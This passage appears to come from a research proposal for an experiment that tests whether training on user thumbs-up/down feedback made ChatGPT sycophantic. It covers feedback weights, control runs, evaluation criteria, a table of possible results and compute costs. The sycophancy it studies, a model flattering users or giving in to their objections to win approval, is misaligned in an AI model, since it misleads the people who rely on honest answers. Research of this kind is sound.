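Chatbot Arena could supply the feedback. Its voters compare two replies, whereas ChatGPT's users rate one at a time. To convert the votes, the team could keep one reply from each pair and label it thumbs-up if it won and thumbs-down if it lost. When Han, Chen and colleagues did this with another dataset, their reward model lost only about 3% of its accuracy. The team should repeat the main comparison with the Community Alignment dataset. If only Chatbot Arena produces a shift, the result depends on whose feedback the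 laboratory used, and the match with ChatGPT is much less certain.

Since OpenAI's weight on clicks is not public, the team should train with weights from 10% to 60% and publish the whole curve. A sharp rise would support the idea that the changes pushed the model past a threshold, while a steady slope would suggest that a smaller weight does proportionally less harm. They should also publish results from several points in training, because the effect might not appear if a run is too short.

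Before training starts, the team would fix its test questions, grading instructions and the size of change that counts as a shift. OpenAI's record suggests three things to look for together:

1. Sycophancy rises. The tests should include posts by people at fault, some with a request for honesty, and factual questions followed by an objection.
2. People who try both versions briefly prefer the new one.
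3. Scores in mathematics, coding and general helpfulness stay about the same or improve.

This combination is less likely to arise by chance than a rise in sycophancy alone. The team could easily extend the test by asking the same people again after two weeks of use, since OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The graders shouldn't know which version wrote a reply, and any language model among them should predate April 2025.

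The experiment also needs control updates that should not cause a shift. These could use thumbs ratings shuffled at random among the replies, so that they no longer reflect what anyone liked, or open models whose training history is known. Blank and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic and Tülu 3 slightly less so. A shortened version of each model's preference training should therefore increase sycophancy in OLMo 3 but not in Tülu 3. If it increases sycophancy in both, the laboratory's method exaggerates the effect.

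| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Feedback alone causes nearly all of the rise | User feedback is sufficient if it has enough weight |
| Each change alone does little, but all three together cause a large rise | OpenAI's account of combined changes is plausible |
| The rise is just as large without feedback | New examples or memory can cause such a shift, and feedback may have had a smaller role than OpenAI thinks |
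| Shuffled thumbs cause the same rise | Something in the training procedure is responsible, not users' preferences |
| No recipe causes a rise | Little, because the model, the feedback or the strength of training may differ too much from OpenAI's |

Even the second result would not prove what happened inside OpenAI, because a 7-billion-parameter model and Chatbot Arena's voters are stand-ins for OpenAI's own model and users. Testing a larger model would help but would take far more computing time. Meta used 256 high-end processors for one to two days per training run, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours, so 40 runs would take about 250,000 to 500,000 processor-hours. A more practical plan is to complete all 40 runs on the small model and then repeat three recipes at Meta's scale: no changes, feedback alone, and all three changes together.
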